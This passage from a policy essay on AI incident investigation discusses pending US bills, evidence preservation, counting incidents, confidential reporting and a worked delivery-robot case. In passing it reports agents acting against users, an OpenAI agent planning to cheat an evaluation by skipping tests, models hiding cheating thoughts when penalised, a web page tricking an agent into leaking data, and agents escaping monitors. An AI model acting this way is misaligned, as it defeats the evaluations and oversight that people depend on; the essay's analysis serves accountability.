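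Investigating every known case would take a large staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and METR says a full inquiry could take weeks or months. If each inquiry needed five people for three months, investigating all 44 would occupy 55 people for a year. The NTSB handles a much larger caseload because most of its cases are small. An AI body could do the same by publishing short factual accounts of most incidents and reserving full inquiries for a few.

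A new bipartisan board to investigate AI incidents would need subpoena power and protection from sudden closure. The government dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no basis in statute, in the middle of an inquiry. A board created by statute is harder to abolish, though Congress could still cut its budget. Under Markey's bill, the president would appoint five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party.

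### Bills that would create regulators

Several other bills before Congress would have companies report incidents to an agency that can also act against them. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers federal oversight of advanced AI. Its July version would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and three of the four types of incident would count even if they caused no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Large developers would also need independent audits, the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An auditor normally checks whether a company follows its stated procedures, while an accident investigator starts with a failure and may find that the procedures themselves were wrong.

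Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a failure as it happened. The regulator could ask why a model had failed, but the company would be explaining its mistakes to the agency that could block its next model.

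The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would allow a cabinet secretary to work with other agencies to "receive, analyze, and act upon reports". A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies report incidents to the government and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Shutting a model down may be necessary in an emergency, but investigators would still need a working copy afterwards.

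Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The board would develop tests and best practices but would not investigate failures. Companies and researchers could voluntarily share information about incidents with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would have to protect the confidentiality of those affected.

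Warner's bill could still help investigators indirectly. At least 21 days before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to give a centre at the National Security Agency access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it. If the centre kept a copy, investigators could later test the released version even after the developer had updated it. They would not have a copy of a model that was never released.

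### The records an inquiry needs

Investigators cannot recover logs that nobody kept, whatever their powers. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the businesses using their agents retain logs, documentation and tool information, and provide them to investigators on request. They match these records to three possible sources of a failure.

| Where the cause lay | Example | Useful record |
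|---|---|---|
| The system | In May 2025 a changed instruction led xAI's Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Dated copies of the chatbot's standing instructions |
| The situation | A customer service agent gives generic advice because it cannot reach the customer's order history | Each request the agent sent to a tool, and the tool's reply |
| The agent's thinking | An OpenAI agent planned to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests | The transcript, including the agent's written reasoning |

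The categories overlap, and most incidents have several causes. If a web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, one cause is in the situation (the malicious page) and another is in the system (the lack of a filter that would have caught it). The agent's developer can add the filter, and the business using the agent can block the page.

Developers can also make evidence less reliable before an incident happens. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for thinking about cheating led some of them to hide what they were doing. Investigators therefore need to know how the developer trained the model's written reasoning, because a transcript without suspicious thoughts is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the developer penalised those thoughts.

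Technical records cannot show why people let a risky system continue. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve records of changes made after release, the safeguards a company said it had, and how staff approved decisions or passed on concerns. In the Hugging Face case, such records might show who approved restarting the hacking tests.

The model must remain usable, even if the developer has restricted access to it, as OpenAI did with its research model. A rule on preserving evidence should let authorised investigators run the model in a secure place, with the software and tools it had at the time of the incident.

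Keeping all logs forever would create a huge store of private conversations. Removing names would not fully protect people's privacy, because other details can identify them. A company could delete ordinary logs after a fixed period and preserve those connected with an incident, but the period can't be very short. OpenAI learned of the June breach in Australia only in August, so a 30-day limit could have erased the logs before anyone knew to look for them.

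### What counts as one incident

Investigators also need agreed definitions before they can compare cases. Sidhu and colleagues list several open questions, beginning with whether an event that could have caused harm but didn't counts as an incident. They note that other high-risk industries systematically record near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Incidents are harder to count for software than for aircraft. If the same fault makes 500 delivery robots stop in the road on one evening, a database might record one incident or 500. A single entry would hide the number of people affected, while 500 entries would make one bad update look like 500 separate failures. A sensible record would list one fault with 500 occurrences, but someone would have to establish that the fault was the same.

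It is also unclear how to classify incidents. Some systems sort them by cause and others by harm, and Sidhu and colleagues think a database can use both. They are less sure how to choose categories that will last. A database that groups failures by technology may soon have most new cases under "other", but if its managers keep revising the categories, they can no longer compare one year with the next.

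Companies' own monitoring will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An investigation body that relied on developers' alarms would probably learn too little about harms spread among many users. CSET's proposal for reports from the public would help if people realise that an AI system was involved, which the German wiki's moderator did not.

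### Keeping reports apart from penalties

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. They found that systems collecting reports for both learning and punishment were rare, because the two purposes require different rules.

Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be necessary, one for companies to share safety information voluntarily and another for members of the public to report harm. A regulator could use the public's reports to decide whom to audit, so it could still find out about a company's failure without relying on the company to disclose it.

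The same reasoning applies to the EU AI Act, under which companies report to authorities that can penalise them. The EU could keep those duties and add a confidential channel, run by a body with no enforcement powers, for near misses and other events that nobody has to report. An engineer could then report a dangerous test that caused no harm, and her account would not go to the AI Office. The channel would need firm limits, or a company might send serious incidents there to keep them from its regulator. NASA's aviation reporting system deals with this problem by excluding reports of accidents and crimes from its protections.

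If the confidential office is separate from the regulator and cannot pass on what it knows, the regulator may fail to stop a continuing danger. An AI body would need an exception to confidentiality for such dangers, like the one for England's health investigators.

### Objections to a new body

Some members of Congress doubt that the United States needs another agency. At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, as Johnson reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members of the subcommittee suggested existing legislation might provide the means to deal with AI-driven attacks.

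Existing laws may be enough for enforcement. California has already sued OpenAI under laws that predate the state's AI rules. But a court can decide that a company broke the law without finding out which part of a model's training caused the failure, and a settlement may end the search for the cause. Existing agencies also know the products they investigate better than a general AI body would, so it would make little sense for a new agency to take over the investigation of a car crash from the NTSB or a faulty scanner from the FDA. The new agency could lend them people who know how to test models, and lead investigations only where no specialised investigator exists.

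Congress could also investigate without creating a new body. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026), who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, urged it to hold hearings and obtain the incident reports and technical findings, and called for compulsory incident reporting and independent safety assessments. Congressional committees can already issue subpoenas, so they could begin hearings sooner than a new agency could start work. Committees are less suited to months of technical testing, and legislators have political reasons to decide who is to blame before they know the cause.

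The shortage of independent experts is a more serious practical problem. The people best able to investigate an advanced model often work for its developer, used to work there, or hope to be invited back. METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical support to the EU's AI Office. A new body could start with a small permanent team and hire specialists for each case, as the NTSB is allowed to. It could also let the developer's engineers take part in fact-finding under rules like the NTSB's. Neither would make the experts wholly independent, but the investigators would no longer need the company's invitation.

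Industry could still gain influence through appointments. Warner's board would include experts who work for AI developers. These experts would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of decisions that directly and materially benefited their employers. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies they examine. Markey's board would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, so if Congress also put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, the board might have to criticise the department it worked with. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, partly to avoid this conflict.

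Companies also fear losing trade secrets. A thorough inquiry may involve the model's weights, its training data and the methods that make it better than its rivals. Investigators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises or in a secure government facility, and a statute can punish leaks. The company should be able to identify its secrets in a draft report, but the investigators should decide what to remove. OpenAI made that decision for METR's report.

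Publishing the findings might help attackers, as critics of a cybersecurity board have warned. A report describing how AI agents escaped their monitors could also end up in the training data of later models. The body could publish the cause and the recommended fix while giving the exact method only to developers who need to test for it. It should still publish enough for outsiders to judge whether the recommendations follow from the evidence.

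Victims worry that a safety body will withhold evidence they need. If the law protects only confidential interviews and the investigators' working papers from disclosure, a victim can still demand the developer's logs, test results and saved model in a lawsuit. But a law that protected everything the body handled would let a company put evidence out of reach by giving it to investigators. Investigators could avoid this by taking copies and requiring the developer to keep the originals.

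### The delivery robot under a federal investigator

Suppose Congress has created Arnold and Llerena's federal body and allowed it to investigate serious injuries caused by autonomous machines. A delivery robot then breaks a pedestrian's leg at dusk in an American city.

The courier firm that operates the robot and the developer that trained its model report the accident on Friday evening. The body tells them to save the robot's logs, the model and the surrounding software before changing anything. The developer makes two copies, sends one to a secure server, and installs the correction on Saturday as planned. Without the new body, the developer might have overwritten the only copy of the faulty version.

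The following week, investigators run the saved model through 1,000 simulated versions of each of three scenes. It fails to stop 300 times for a pedestrian with an umbrella at dusk, 4 times for one without an umbrella at dusk, and 6 times for one with an umbrella in daylight. Neither the umbrella nor the poor light causes many failures on its own, so the investigators look for dusk scenes with umbrellas in the training data and find almost none. Within days, the body warns another manufacturer that trained its robots on the same images. The developer's own inquiry would probably have covered only its own fleet.

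The remote supervisor tells the investigators in confidence that she was watching twelve robots at once and had stopped looking at most of them. The investigators recommend a limit on the number of robots per supervisor. Police do not receive her interview, but they can take the robot, obtain a copy of the logs with a warrant, and question her separately, though she may refuse to answer. Her employer cannot use the confidentiality of her interview to conceal how many robots she had to watch, because the staffing records show the number.

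The city's regulator can still suspend the robots, and it now has a tested explanation to help it decide when they can return. The pedestrian's lawyer can use the factual record of the simulations. If Congress copies the NTSB's rule on evidence, the lawyer will still need an expert to testify about the cause, but that expert can test the same saved model.

The body would not decide whether the courier firm or the developer should pay for the broken leg. It might not investigate the accident at all. With a few dozen staff and far more serious cases waiting, it could reasonably record the report, order the firms to preserve the evidence, and open a full inquiry only after a second robot hit someone carrying an umbrella.
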